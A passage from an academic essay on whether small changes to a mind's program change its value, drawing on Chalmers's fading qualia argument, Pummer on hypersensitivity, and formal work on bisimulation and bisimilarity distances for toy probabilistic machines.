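Another series keeps a mind's organisation fixed and changes only its material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supposes for the sake of argument that a silicon system organised exactly like a human brain could lack experiences. Engineers could then replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, then two neighbouring neurons, and so on until only chips remain. Everyone in the series would behave the same way, including in what they said about what they saw.

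If replacing a brain's neurons with chips one at a time ends experience, the experience must either vanish at a single step or fade. In the first case, someone could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for a chip. Chalmers finds this implausible because every known fundamental law is continuous. Even where a small cause has a large effect, intermediate causes have intermediate effects.

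Fading leads to a different problem. Joe, who is halfway along the series, is at a basketball game and believes he is seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He is rational and paying attention, yet wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to doubt that such a conscious being could exist, and concludes that experience doesn't change at all as chips replace neurons.

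For a computationalist about value, this supports valuing every system in the series equally. But the argument requires each chip to do exactly what its neuron did, so it doesn't cover a series in which the processing changes, such as one from M to NUDGED.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects to the related argument in which someone's experience switches back and forth unnoticed. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection could miss a real change. If he is right, Joe's mistakes may not be absurd either. One reader replied that Chalmers already grants that such cases are logically possible. That is fair, but the argument still depends on how reliable introspection is. An opponent could also say that the quantity of experience falls while its character stays the same, as Bostrom says of unreliable components. Joe would then be right that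 he sees bright red, though there would be less of his experience.

### Why a slight change should not make a radical difference

Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* calls the kind of jump that Parfit and Chalmers find so hard to believe *hypersensitivity*. It occurs when a slight difference between two things in one respect is enough by itself to make them differ enormously in another. For example, one additional mild obscenity might make somebody deserve hell instead of heaven, or one fewer stubbed toe might make one life radically better than another.

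The general argument for gradual value holds that a mind's value depends on certain facts about it, and that a slight change in those facts should not by itself make a radical difference to its value. Value should therefore change in small steps over a series of slight changes, although many small steps can add up to a huge loss. This makes Parfit's spectra somewhat less puzzling, because if each switch reduces value a little, nobody has to infer that a thousand switches leave it unchanged.

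Some people reply that a jump exists but its location is indeterminate. Pummer argues that this doesn't help much. If a hundred worlds were alike in every natural respect, but ninety-nine were very good and one was not good at all, saying that there is no fact about which world is the exception would make the situation less arbitrary but no easier to believe.

But avoiding hypersensitivity everywhere leads to a conclusion that is hard to accept. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, considers a series of pains from torture to an annoying hangnail, each only just less intense than the one before. If making a pain much longer always outweighs a slight drop in its intensity, then each step can be for the worse, and some enormous number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Anyone who denies this must either accept that, somewhere in the series, no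 amount of additional time can outweigh a barely noticeable difference in intensity, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. However, Pummer reaches the same conclusion by a similar argument that doesn't assume "worse than" carries over.

The same construction works with near-variants if we simplify a mind very slightly, run many more copies of it, and repeat. If additional copies can always make up for a slight simplification, a vast number of barely conscious programs will be better than one flourishing person. Someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that further near-copies eventually add almost nothing. But Pummer counts the corresponding limit on the badness of longer pains as a way of accepting hypersensitivity, so this reply may also require accepting it.

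### Sharp boundaries and reversed signs

Some philosophers believe that even a vague word like "heap" has an exact boundary, although nobody can know where it is. If removing one grain can turn a heap into something else, perhaps removing one memory can turn a person into somebody else. Pummer doesn't find a cutoff for heaps very puzzling, because being a heap is just a matter of having enough grains in a suitable arrangement. Someone who thinks value changes gradually can similarly accept a sharp boundary for "same person", provided value doesn't jump at that boundary.

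Consciousness is a harder case. Pummer imagines a patient gradually going under anaesthetic and finds it intuitive that, at every stage, there either is or isn't something it is like to be the patient. Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny that there must always be a definite answer. But even if consciousness begins sharply, value could still increase gradually, provided the first faint experience matters very little.

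A threshold can also arise without any strange law of nature. An example is a version of the toy machine M that starts in content and can never leave distress. If its probability of leaving content is exactly 0, it scores +1 forever. If the probability is even slightly higher, it eventually gets stuck in distress, and its long-run average is −1. Chalmers says that continuous dependencies can't add up to a discontinuous one, which is true for any fixed number of ticks. The jump appears only when the run has no end, and some measures of distance between machines can jump too. For a mind with a limited lifetime, the average score would at worst fall steeply as the probability rises.

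FLIPPED, a program with one reversed symbol, looks like a more direct counterexample to gradual value. It differs from M by two characters of code, yet it averages −2/3 per tick instead of 2/3. Pummer responds to such cases by distinguishing a slight difference that matters so much by itself from one that merely causes many others. A feather that tips a balanced scale can set off a long row of dominoes, but the large difference comes from the whole row of fallen dominoes. Likewise, the two characters in FLIPPED change the word displayed at every tick.

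If M and FLIPPED read the same random numbers, they eventually show opposite words at every tick, whichever states they start in. M and NUDGED, also reading the same random numbers, disagree on about 2% of ticks. For each pair, the difference in average score divided by the share of ticks on which they disagree is 4/3. By this measure FLIPPED is no more abrupt than NUDGED, although it was about 24 times as abrupt per edit. The example is therefore a stronger objection to edit distance than to gradual value.

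This reply is harder to defend at the moment of the edit, before its effects have spread. If one symbol decides whether a mind enjoys or suffers, a gradualist must say either that the feeling changes only as the effects spread, or that the edit made a large difference from the start. Chalmers's account of computation favours the second answer, because reversing a symbol can change how a mind would respond to many situations, including ones that never arise.

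FLIPPED moves between states exactly as M does, so a measure that ignores the labels will put the two at distance zero despite their opposite scores. FLIPPED's usual state counts as bad because this toy example stipulates that the displayed word decides the score. In a real mind, distress presumably has effects of its own, such as avoidance and complaint. If two words on a display were swapped and those effects were left alone, the mind might still be contented and only its display would be wrong.

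*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a real sign error at OpenAI, which occurred while researchers were training GPT-2, a text generator, to produce continuations that people would rate highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and soon the model produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

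The bug was a small edit to the training program, but the trained model behaved very differently from the intended one. This doesn't show that a small edit can reverse a feeling, because the bug reversed the sign of people's ratings, not of the model's welfare.

### How people judge changed minds

*The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes five experiments in which Strohminger and Nichols asked people how much losing a single trait or ability in an accident would make someone a different person. Participants judged that changes in traits such as honesty and empathy did so more than changes in memories, preferences or desires. So people seem to give some psychological links more weight than others when they judge whether someone is the same person.

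Starmans and Bloom (2018) objected that these studies confuse similarity with identity. If Jim loses his conscience, people may call him a different person, but they don't think he needs a new passport or that his debts have disappeared. Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two ideas: *tas pats* for the very same one and *toks pats* for one just like it. Everett and colleagues cite a study by Berniūnas and Dranseika in which, when the question made this distinction explicit, Lithuanian speakers were more likely to say that somebody remained the same person after losing their memories.

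To meet the objection, Everett and colleagues asked about duties as well as sameness. They recruited 290 Americans online and asked each to think of somebody close to them (the "partner"). In the story, a mad scientist swaps the brains of the partner and a stranger. Depending on the participant's group, both patients are otherwise unchanged, lose all their memories, or lose their moral conscience. Participants then said which patient was the real partner.

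| Change to both patients | Partner's brain, stranger's body | Stranger's brain, partner's body | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychological change | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Loss of memories | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| Loss of conscience | 51% | 9% | 40% |

Participants also had to choose which patient would get the only dose of a life-saving drug. Most chose the one with their partner's brain, but more people chose to save neither when the patients had lost their conscience than in the other two groups. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people's judgements follow something like identity, because mere dissimilarity should not change their duties. But people may instead be reluctant to save anybody without a conscience, whether or not they think it is the same person.

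The percentages don't show that individual judgements change gradually, either, because they could fall smoothly across a group even if every participant had a sharp cutoff, as long as the cutoffs differed. The study also used complete losses of memory or conscience, so it reveals little about how people would judge a mind with 1% of its memories missing.

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tested whether a sense of connection to one's future self affects choices about money. They had university students close to graduation read either that graduating would change their identity greatly or that it would change it little. Those who expected a greater change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. McMahan's rule would recommend a difference in this direction, but the result doesn't show that the students were right to discount the future. People who save little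 for retirement because they expect to become different may be weighing their interests correctly, or they may be treating their older selves unfairly.

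## Proofs about exact step-by-step matching: simulation and bisimulation

Intuition alone can't settle whether a recoded mind still carries out the same computation. Computer scientists have exact definitions for this kind of question, because engineers who replace a machine want proof that the replacement will behave like the original.

Comparing the functions that two programs compute isn't enough, because programs that give the same result when run alone can differ when they interact with something else, as minds constantly do. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, compares a program that sets X to 2 with one that sets X to 1 and then adds 1. Run alone, both leave X at 2. But if another program running at the same time sets X to 2 between the second program's two steps, X ends at 3.

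### Matching machines move by move

A *labelled transition system* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a list of moves, each leading from one state to another by some action. In Sangiorgi's example of a vending machine, inserting a coin takes the machine from idle to a state where the customer can press a button for tea or coffee. Collecting the drink returns it to idle.

A relation R between states is a *simulation* if it meets this condition:

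whenever P R Q and P can move by action a to P′, Q can also move by a to some Q′ with P′ R Q′

Q is then said to simulate P. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), Milner proposed treating two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other. This equivalence ignores details such as how a program represents its data, and Milner regarded the resulting classes as approximations to algorithms.

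A *bisimulation*, which David Park introduced in 1981, is a relation that meets the condition in both directions, so P must also be able to match every move of Q. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation pairs them. The definition looks circular because whether two states match depends on whether the states after them match. A proof consists of proposing a list of pairs and checking that every move by either state in a pair can be matched by the other, with the resulting states also paired on the list. Sangiorgi compares a two-state machine that alternates between actions a and b with a three-state machine that does the same. Two pairs are not enough because the larger machine reaches its third state after one a and one b, but adding a pair for that state completes the proof.

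Mutual simulation is weaker than bisimulation because it allows a different pairing for each direction. Suppose a working vending machine always offers both tea and coffee after a coin, while a faulty one moves unpredictably to a state that offers only tea, only coffee, or both. The working machine can match anything the faulty one does, and the faulty one can match the working one by moving to the state that offers both drinks, so each simulates the other. But they aren't bisimilar. If the faulty machine moves to its tea-only state, the working machine can respond only by moving to the state that offers both drinks, and then only the working machine can serve coffee.

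Minds could differ in the same way. Suppose that after a shock, one mind can always either recover or despair. A second mind unpredictably becomes able to do either, able only to recover, or able only to despair. The same sequences of moods are possible for both minds, and each simulates the other, but only the second can become unable to recover. Computationalists who follow Chalmers should care about this difference, because they think a mind's computation depends partly on transitions the mind never makes.

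### Matching probabilities

The toy machine M moves by chance, so its probabilities have to match too. Larsen and Skou extended bisimulation to such machines, building on work by Kemeny and Snell. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. A sorting of the states into classes is a *probabilistic bisimulation* if any two states in the same class have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each class.

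To compare M with SPLIT, which has two content states, we first assign probabilities to SPLIT's moves. Each content state stays put with probability 0.6, moves to the other with probability 0.3, and moves to distress with probability 0.1. From distress, SPLIT moves to each content state with probability 0.25 and stays in distress with probability 0.5. We group the two machines' three content states into one class and their two distress states into another.

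| State | Probability of moving into the content class | Probability of moving into the distress class |
|---|---|---|
| M, content | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SPLIT, content 1 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SPLIT, content 2 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| M, distress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SPLIT, distress | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

States in the same class have the same probabilities, so M and SPLIT are bisimilar. If they start in matching states, they have the same chance of being in each class at the next tick, and so on for every later tick. They are therefore equally likely to display any sequence of words, and both average 2/3 per tick.

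### Compression that costs nothing

Merging the states in each class produces a smaller machine that behaves the same way. *Bisimulation lumping*, as *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) describes it, uses the largest possible bisimulation, which gives the smallest equivalent machine. The usual way to find it is *partition refinement*, which starts with large groups of states and splits them only when necessary. According to *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022), virtually all known algorithms for bisimilarity work like this. For SPLIT, the procedure is short:

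1. Group the states by score, which gives {content 1, content 2} and {distress}.
2. Compare the states' probabilities of moving into {distress}. Both content states have 0.1, so they stay together.
3. Compare their probabilities of moving into {content 1, content 2}. Both have 0.9, so they still stay together.
4. No group can split another, so merge the two content states.

The resulting machine is M. If content 2 had led to distress with probability 0.11, step 2 would have separated the content states, leaving nothing to merge.

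The standard algorithm in *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) takes time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the machine. But the number of states can double with each added on-off part, so a machine with just 300 such parts can have about 10⁹⁰ states, and it would be impossible to compress a brain by listing its states.

Suppose the firm storing Shriya's backup could compress it into a bisimilar machine with fewer states. A Lipschitz bound limits the difference in value between two machines to a constant multiple of the distance between them, so if bisimilar machines are at distance zero, they must have the same value. A theory of value built on bisimulation must therefore give the compressed Shriya the same stand-alone value as the original, however many states the firm has removed.

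Merging also removes duplicates. Suppose a computer runs two copies of M, which start in the same state and read the same random numbers, and displays the word they both produce. The whole computer is bisimilar to a single M. Anyone who used bisimulation to value whole computers would therefore count the two runs as one, as Unification does, without having argued for Unification. A defender of Duplication has to count the runs first and then ask which computation each one carries out.

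### Choosing the labels

All of this depends on which features of a state the labels record. Fatmi and colleagues note that if every state has the same label, all states are bisimilar. Without the words "content" and "distress", M would match FLIPPED, NUDGED, and even a machine with a single state that never changes.

Labelling only inputs and outputs also ignores the computation between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes a machine that outputs zero whatever it receives. Another machine does a long calculation to test whether its input is prime, but outputs zero at every step, including the last. The two behave identically, so merging states by their outputs reduces the prime-tester to the first machine.

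Chalmers uses this kind of merging to pose a problem for functionalism. Any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour reduce to a common simpler one. If a mind depends only on the simplest automaton that both produces its behaviour and is carried out by its more complex machinery, then any two systems that behave alike would have the same mental properties. Chalmers concludes that functionalists must either give up the assumption that additional structure is irrelevant or stop using finite automata to describe minds. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, is much less troubled by this kind of result, and argues that a brain-like input-output architecture is enough for a conscious mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

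At the other extreme, the labels could record everything, including where each item sits in memory. Then SPLIT would no longer match M, and a translation of Shriya's file into another programming language wouldn't match the original. Labeling each state with what the mind feels in it is more appealing, but it requires already knowing which states feel the same, which is much of what a measure of similarity was meant to help us find out.

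Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, argues that a theory of when a physical system carries out a computation should use bisimulation instead of a one-to-one correspondence between states. The theory then can't distinguish a system that matches the computation state for state from one that is only bisimilar to it. Scheutz thinks computationalism remains tenable despite this, but that the consequences for functionalism are unclear.

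### States with parts

Chalmers's own solution is to replace finite automata, whose states have no parts, with *combinatorial-state automata*. Each state is a list of substates, one for each part, and the rules specify how each part's next substate depends on the current substates. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part.

For finite machines, dividing states into substates adds no computing power, because a single state without parts can stand for each combination of substates. But the hardware must meet much stricter conditions. Chalmers shows that the machine that always outputs zero would count as implementing the prime-testing automaton if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs. Each history of inputs leaves the record in a different physical state, so one could map these states to the prime-tester's states in a way that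 makes every transition correct. This trick becomes impractical if the automaton has parts that must vary independently, because a fake with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

A test that matched machines part by part would be stricter than bisimulation. It could distinguish one run of M from two synchronised runs, because each run would have its own parts. It would also reject some compressions that bisimulation allows, such as reducing the prime-tester to a machine that has no parts for doing the calculation. If matching parts matters, the compressed Shriya might have lost some of what made her a mind, even if she behaves exactly as before.

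But requiring a separate region for each part may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory can store the same variable in different places at different times, and few people would say this changes the program. Chalmers suggests a looser requirement might work, but doesn't work out the details.

### Hidden steps

Recoding often changes how many steps a program takes. If one instruction in Shriya's original file becomes five in the translation, exact bisimulation can fail even when the extra steps are only bookkeeping. *Weak bisimulation* handles this by marking some moves as hidden. A machine can match a visible move with the same visible move plus any number of hidden moves before or after it. It can match a hidden move with any number of hidden moves, including none.

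This is useful for translations, but it makes the choice of what to hide very important. If the prime-tester's calculation is hidden, it doesn't count in the comparison. Likewise, if the moments between the djinn's chosen times are hidden, a simulation that leaves them out may still match.

Hiding steps can also discard information about duration. A variant called *stutter bisimulation* lets one machine match a single step with several, provided the label stays the same until the last of them. Suppose one machine alternates between one tick of "content" and one of "distress", while another spends nine ticks in "content" for each tick in "distress". They match because both go from content to distress and back. But if content scores +1 and distress scores −1, their average scores are 0 and 0.8. If the duration of an experience matters, these machines can't have the same value, so a theory of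 value would have to track time separately.

### Containing at least this mind

Simulation can hold in only one direction, so it might express the idea that one mind contains another. If engineers remove a skill from a program and change nothing else, the full version can match every move of the trimmed one, but not vice versa. Running the trimmed version might then add no value if the full one is already running, but running the full version could still add value if only the trimmed one is. A symmetric distance can't express this difference.

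A machine that contains more of a mind isn't always worth more. A version of M could have a 1% chance of shutting down for good at each tick, taken from its chance of staying in the same state. Under the definition of probabilistic simulation in *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi (Long Version)* (2014), the simulating machine's chances must be at least as high as those it matches, so M simulates this version but not vice versa. M is worth more because it has more ticks and their average score is positive. FLIPPED likewise simulates a version of itself that can shut down, but FLIPPED is worth less than that version.

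If neither machine can shut down, one-way matching between machines like M implies bisimulation. Each state's probabilities add up to 1, so matching all of one machine's probability uses up all of the other's. M therefore can't be a proper part of another such machine in this sense.

For machines whose moves don't have probabilities, simulation has the opposite problem of being far too easy to satisfy. A one-state machine that accepts every action and always returns to the same state simulates every machine that uses those actions. Anyone who took simulation as proof that a mind was present would have to conclude that this one-state machine contains every possible mind.

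### Why NUDGED fails completely

NUDGED, which moves from content to distress with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1, isn't bisimilar to M. The two content states can't match, because their chances of moving to distress differ. The distress states can't match either, because each leads half the time to a content state that has no counterpart in the other machine. Even a difference of 0.0000001 in that one probability would leave no state of M matched with any state of NUDGED.

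*Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Deng and Du, 2018) constructs a formal language in which two states are bisimilar exactly when the same statements are true of both. So whenever two states are not bisimilar, some statement in the language is true of only one of them. One statement that separates M from NUDGED is that the next word after "content" will be "distress" with probability 0.1. Bisimilarity doesn't measure how much this difference matters.

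Exact equality is also a poor standard for physical machines. Fatmi and colleagues point out that transition probabilities usually come from experiments and are only approximate. Two chips made to the same design may fail at slightly different rates, so if the labels and probabilities are precise enough, even two runs of Shriya's unaltered file could count as different computations. Bisimilarity also can't distinguish a slight change from a disastrous one. NUDGED and a machine that never leaves distress both fail the test, although NUDGED loses only 0.027 per tick and the other machine loses 5/3. Bisimilarity distance is meant to distinguish such cases by replacing the yes-or-no answer with a number from 0 to 1.

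## Proofs about graded matching and when it jumps

Giacalone, Jou and Smolka proposed in 1990 that computer scientists measure how closely two machines match, instead of only checking whether they match exactly. Desharnais and three colleagues defined such a measure in 1999, using a logic whose statements can be partly true, and van Breugel and Worrell then showed that the same measure solves a recursive equation. A distance is attractive because it can vary smoothly with a machine's probabilities, so two matching states can stay close when one of them changes slightly (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*). However, the most widely studied of these measures, the *bisimilarity distance*, can jump after a slight change, as it does for M and NUDGED.

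### The least chance of a visible mismatch

M leaves its content state with probability 0.1, and NUDGED with probability 0.11. If both start in content and move independently, they will show different words at the next tick with probability 0.188. But whoever compares them can let a single source of chance drive both. A *coupling* is a joint plan for the next moves of two machines that preserves each machine's own probabilities. This is the best one here:

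| M's next state | NUDGED's next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| content | content | 0.89 |
| distress | distress | 0.10 |
| content | distress | 0.01 |

M still moves to distress 10% of the time and NUDGED 11% of the time, but they now disagree with probability 0.01. No coupling can make this probability lower, because NUDGED's probability of moving to distress is 0.01 higher than M's.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, define the distance with two rules. If two states have different labels, their distance is 1. If they have the same label, then

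d(s, t) = the smallest average of d(s′, t′) that any coupling allows

where s′ and t′ are the states that follow s and t. The rules define distances in terms of other distances, and more than one set of numbers can satisfy them. For two separate runs of M, setting every distance to 1 works, but so does setting the distance between matching states to 0. The definition takes the smallest solution. To find it, start with 0 for every pair and apply the rules again and again. The first round gives 1 to pairs that already look different, the second raises the distance of pairs that might look different one tick later, and so on.

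Each round extends the comparison by one tick, so the final number is the probability that the two machines ever show different labels, under the couplings that make this probability as small as possible. If two states are bisimilar, some coupling keeps them matched forever, so their distance is 0. Conversely, if no visible mismatch ever occurs under some coupling, the pairs of states it passes through match move for move. Distance 0 is therefore equivalent to bisimilarity, and M is at distance 0 from SPLIT.

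The distance between two machines also limits how much their scores can differ on any statement in the logic that Desharnais and colleagues used. If two states are 0.05 apart, their chances of ever reaching distress differ by at most 0.05. For a closely related kind of machine, Deng, Du and Gebler (2018) showed in *Modal Characterisations of Behavioral Pseudometrics* that a logic with a few simple operations is enough to determine the distance exactly.

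### M against NUDGED

Let x be the distance between the two machines' content states and y the distance between their distress states. Both machines leave distress with probability 0.5, so a coupling can make them leave together. The rules give

x = 0.89x + 0.1y + 0.01
y = 0.5x + 0.5y

The second equation makes y equal to x, and the first then makes x equal to 1, so M and NUDGED are at the maximum distance. This is because each tick in the content state carries a 1% risk of a mismatch that no coupling can remove, and in unlimited time a mismatch is certain. If NUDGED's probability were 0.1000001 instead of 0.11, the first mismatch would take about 12 million ticks on average, but the distance would still be 1.

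FLIPPED is also at distance 1 from M, so the distance fails at its purpose of separating slight changes from disastrous ones. The long-run average scores of M and NUDGED are 0.667 and 0.639, and they approach each other smoothly as NUDGED's probability approaches 0.1. The distance, however, stays at 1 and drops to 0 only when the probabilities are equal. A Lipschitz bound stated in this distance would be useless for near-variants of M, because any bound loose enough to allow FLIPPED's score of −2/3 would allow NUDGED the same score.

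One remedy is to give less weight to mismatches that come later. Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini (2016), in *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*, multiply the distance by a *discount factor* λ at every step. With λ = 1, a difference counts in full however late it appears. With a smaller λ, a first mismatch at tick t counts as λ to the power t, so at λ = 0.9 a first mismatch at tick 10 counts as about 0.35. The equations become

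x = λ(0.89x + 0.1y + 0.01)
y = λ(0.5x + 0.5y)

At λ = 0.9, y is about 0.818x and x is about 0.072. At λ = 0.99, x is about 0.45. FLIPPED, started in the state where it shows "content", is at distance 0.78 from M at λ = 0.9 and 0.98 at λ = 0.99. Discounting thus restores the difference between a nudge and a reversal, but the size of the difference depends heavily on λ.

### How distance limits differences in value

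Discounting also gives a guarantee about value. Suppose the value of a run is a weighted average of its scores, with weight (1 − λ)λᵗ on tick t, where ticks count from 0. The weights add up to 1, so the value lies between −1 and +1. If both start in the content state and λ = 0.9, M's run has a value of about 0.719 and NUDGED's about 0.695.

Now run both machines under the best coupling. Until their first mismatch they show the same words and earn the same scores, so those ticks contribute nothing to the difference in value. From the first mismatch at tick T onwards, their scores differ by at most 2 per tick, and the weights of all the remaining ticks add up to λ to the power T. The difference in value is therefore at most 2 times the average of λ to the power T, and this average is the discounted distance:

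|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ 2 · d(s, t)

This is a Lipschitz bound with L = 2. For M and NUDGED, it allows a difference of up to 0.144, but the actual difference is 0.024. The bound is loose because it uses the worst case for everything after the first mismatch. But when M is in content and NUDGED is in distress, the best coupling brings them back into agreement at the next tick with probability 0.6.

Ferns and colleagues define a distance that doesn't waste this information. It adds up differences in score tick by tick instead of stopping at the first mismatch. For machines such as M, which make no choices, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, write it as

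d(s, t) = (1 − λ) · |score of s − score of t| + λ · (the smallest average of d(s′, t′) that any coupling allows)

Scores here run from 0 for distress to 1 for content. Ferns and colleagues prove by induction that this distance bounds the difference in value between two states. If the bound holds for runs of n ticks, then over n + 1 ticks the values differ by at most the difference in the first scores plus the discounted average distance between the next states, and these are the two terms in the formula for the distance. For machines that choose between actions, they compute the distance using the action that makes the two states differ most.

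At λ = 0.9, this distance between M and NUDGED is about 0.0119. Doubling it to convert back to scores of −1 and +1 gives 0.0238, which is exactly the difference in value. The bound is exact here because the best coupling never pairs NUDGED in content with M in distress, so the differences never cancel.

In other cases they do cancel. If a machine alternates between contentment and distress at every tick, and a second run of it starts one tick later, the two runs disagree at every tick. Their distance is therefore 1, the maximum, although neither does better in the long run. The distance compares two states at a given moment, not two programs. Comparing programs also requires choosing which states to line up, because a delay of one tick can put a perfect copy at the maximum distance.

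| Distance from M, both machines starting in content | NUDGED | FLIPPED |
|---|---|---|
| First mismatch, no discount | 1 | 1 |
| First mismatch, λ = 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| First mismatch, λ = 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.78 |
| Every mismatch, λ = 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.56 |
| Long-run share of mismatched ticks | 0.014 | 0.67 |

The last row is the limit of the row above it as λ approaches 1. When M and NUDGED read the same random numbers, they disagree on about 2% of ticks, and a better coupling reduces this to 1.4%. Each disagreement lowers NUDGED's score by 2 points, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.027 in its average score. This version of the distance doesn't jump when NUDGED's probability moves away from 0.1. So the jump from 0 to 1 comes from counting everything after the first mismatch as a mismatch too.

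*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for states that belong to two different machines, as M's and NUDGED's do. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) show in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* that discounted value varies continuously with the distance they define, even for machines with infinitely many states.

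The firm storing Shriya's backup could use such a guarantee for lossy compression. Ferns and colleagues merge all states within a distance ε of a chosen state and prove a limit on how much value the merged machine can gain or lose. With scores from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.9, the limit is 20ε, so if ε is 0.001, merging changes a run's value by at most 0.02. In their test on a 25-cell grid, a more detailed version of the limit was much closer to the real errors, though it too became looser as λ rose.

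These theorems apply only when value is a sum of scores for separate ticks, and they take those scores as given. A small distance guarantees a small difference in value because somebody has already decided how good each state is, so it provides no independent evidence that the scores are right.

### Coins that stay close and coins that don't

In their 2025 work on robust bisimilarity, Fatmi and colleagues use coins to show when the undiscounted distance jumps. In one example, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails and then stops, and somebody else does the same with a coin that lands on tails with probability 0.5 + ε. At each toss, the best coupling gives both coins tails with probability 0.5, both heads with probability 0.5 − ε, and a mismatch with probability ε. The distance x therefore satisfies x = (0.5 − ε)x + ε, so

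x = ε / (0.5 + ε)

A bias of 0.125 gives a distance of 0.2, and the distance shrinks to 0 as the bias does. The mismatch isn't certain here, because both people will probably have stopped before it can happen.

If the two people never stop tossing, any bias puts the coins at distance 1. Fatmi and colleagues illustrate this with a running total that gains a point for tails and loses one for heads. With the fair coin, the total swings back and forth forever, with no limit in either direction. With the biased coin, it eventually climbs towards infinity, however small the bias.

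Another pair of coins produces a jump for a different reason. One coin always shows heads. The other starts on heads, but each toss has probability ε of landing on tails, after which the coin always shows tails. The coins are bisimilar when ε is 0 and at distance 1 for any larger ε.

Both distances are hypersensitive in Pummer's sense, but only the second jump in distance corresponds to a jump in average welfare. If heads is content and tails is distress, a small bias in coins that are tossed forever changes the average score by only 2ε, so average welfare doesn't jump, just as with M and NUDGED. It does jump for the coin that sticks on tails, which works like the earlier version of M that could never leave distress. Changing the distance so that it never jumped would therefore fix the first case but hide a real jump in average welfare in the second.

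### Robust bisimilarity

Fatmi and colleagues ask when the distance between two bisimilar states stays small under every small change to a machine's probabilities, including changes that make a new transition possible. Their answer depends on whether the states are *robustly bisimilar*, meaning that some choice of couplings leads both runs, with probability 1, into the very same state. The fair coins tossed until they land on tails pass this test because both runs end in the same stopped state. The fair coins tossed forever don't pass, and neither do the coins that always show heads.

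The 2025 paper proved that robust bisimilarity is enough for continuity. If two runs will meet with probability 1, they almost certainly meet within some finite number of ticks. A small enough change hardly affects what happens in that time, so the runs still almost certainly meet, and after that they can stay together.

The converse remained a conjecture until the 2026 paper proved it. Suppose two matching runs might stay in different states forever. If we give every state a slightly different small chance of moving to a state with another label, no two distinct states match exactly any more. Each tick then has a tiny chance of producing a mismatch, and over unlimited time the total probability of a mismatch doesn't shrink to zero as the changes do. So the distance between bisimilar states is continuous exactly where they are robustly bisimilar.

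Fatmi and colleagues extended the result to states that don't match. Under any coupling, two runs can meet, show a mismatch, or continue forever in different states that look the same. The distance is continuous exactly when some choice of couplings achieves

probability of meeting = 1 − distance

which leaves no probability for the runs that continue forever. In one of their examples, two states are 0.25 apart, but the probability of meeting is at most 0.25 instead of the required 0.75, and arbitrarily small changes push the distance up to 0.75. Another pair is 0.5 apart and can meet with probability 0.5, so its distance changes only gradually.

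For any given pair of states, small enough changes can make the distance jump up but not down. How small they must be depends on the machines. For example, a machine that leaves content with probability 0.1000001 is at distance 1 from M, but lowering that probability by 0.0000001 reduces the distance to 0. So if engineers can only estimate the probabilities of a mind and its restored backup, a calculated distance of 0 or 1 could be badly wrong.

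A computer can test for robust bisimilarity in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. For the 2025 algorithm, that power is six in the worst case. When Fatmi and colleagues ran it on a laptop, the longest run took about 49 minutes, on a benchmark model called "crowds" with 111,294 states. Ordinary merging took 0.19 seconds on the same model.

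Ordinary merging reduced that model to 81 states, but merging only robustly bisimilar states left 38,770, so almost all of the compression depended on the probabilities being exactly what the model specified. On many other benchmarks the two methods produced machines of the same size, so the amount of compression lost by requiring robustness varies greatly from one machine to another.

The 2026 test covers every pair of states, but it requires calculating all the distances first, which is slow. On a model with 143 states, calculating the distances took 156 seconds and testing continuity took another 253. This was the hardest case. On every other kind of model, the test took less time than calculating the distances. Among the models where ordinary and robust bisimilarity disagreed, the share of pairs with a continuous distance ranged from 8.3% to 94.6%.

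### Why separate copies are never robustly bisimilar

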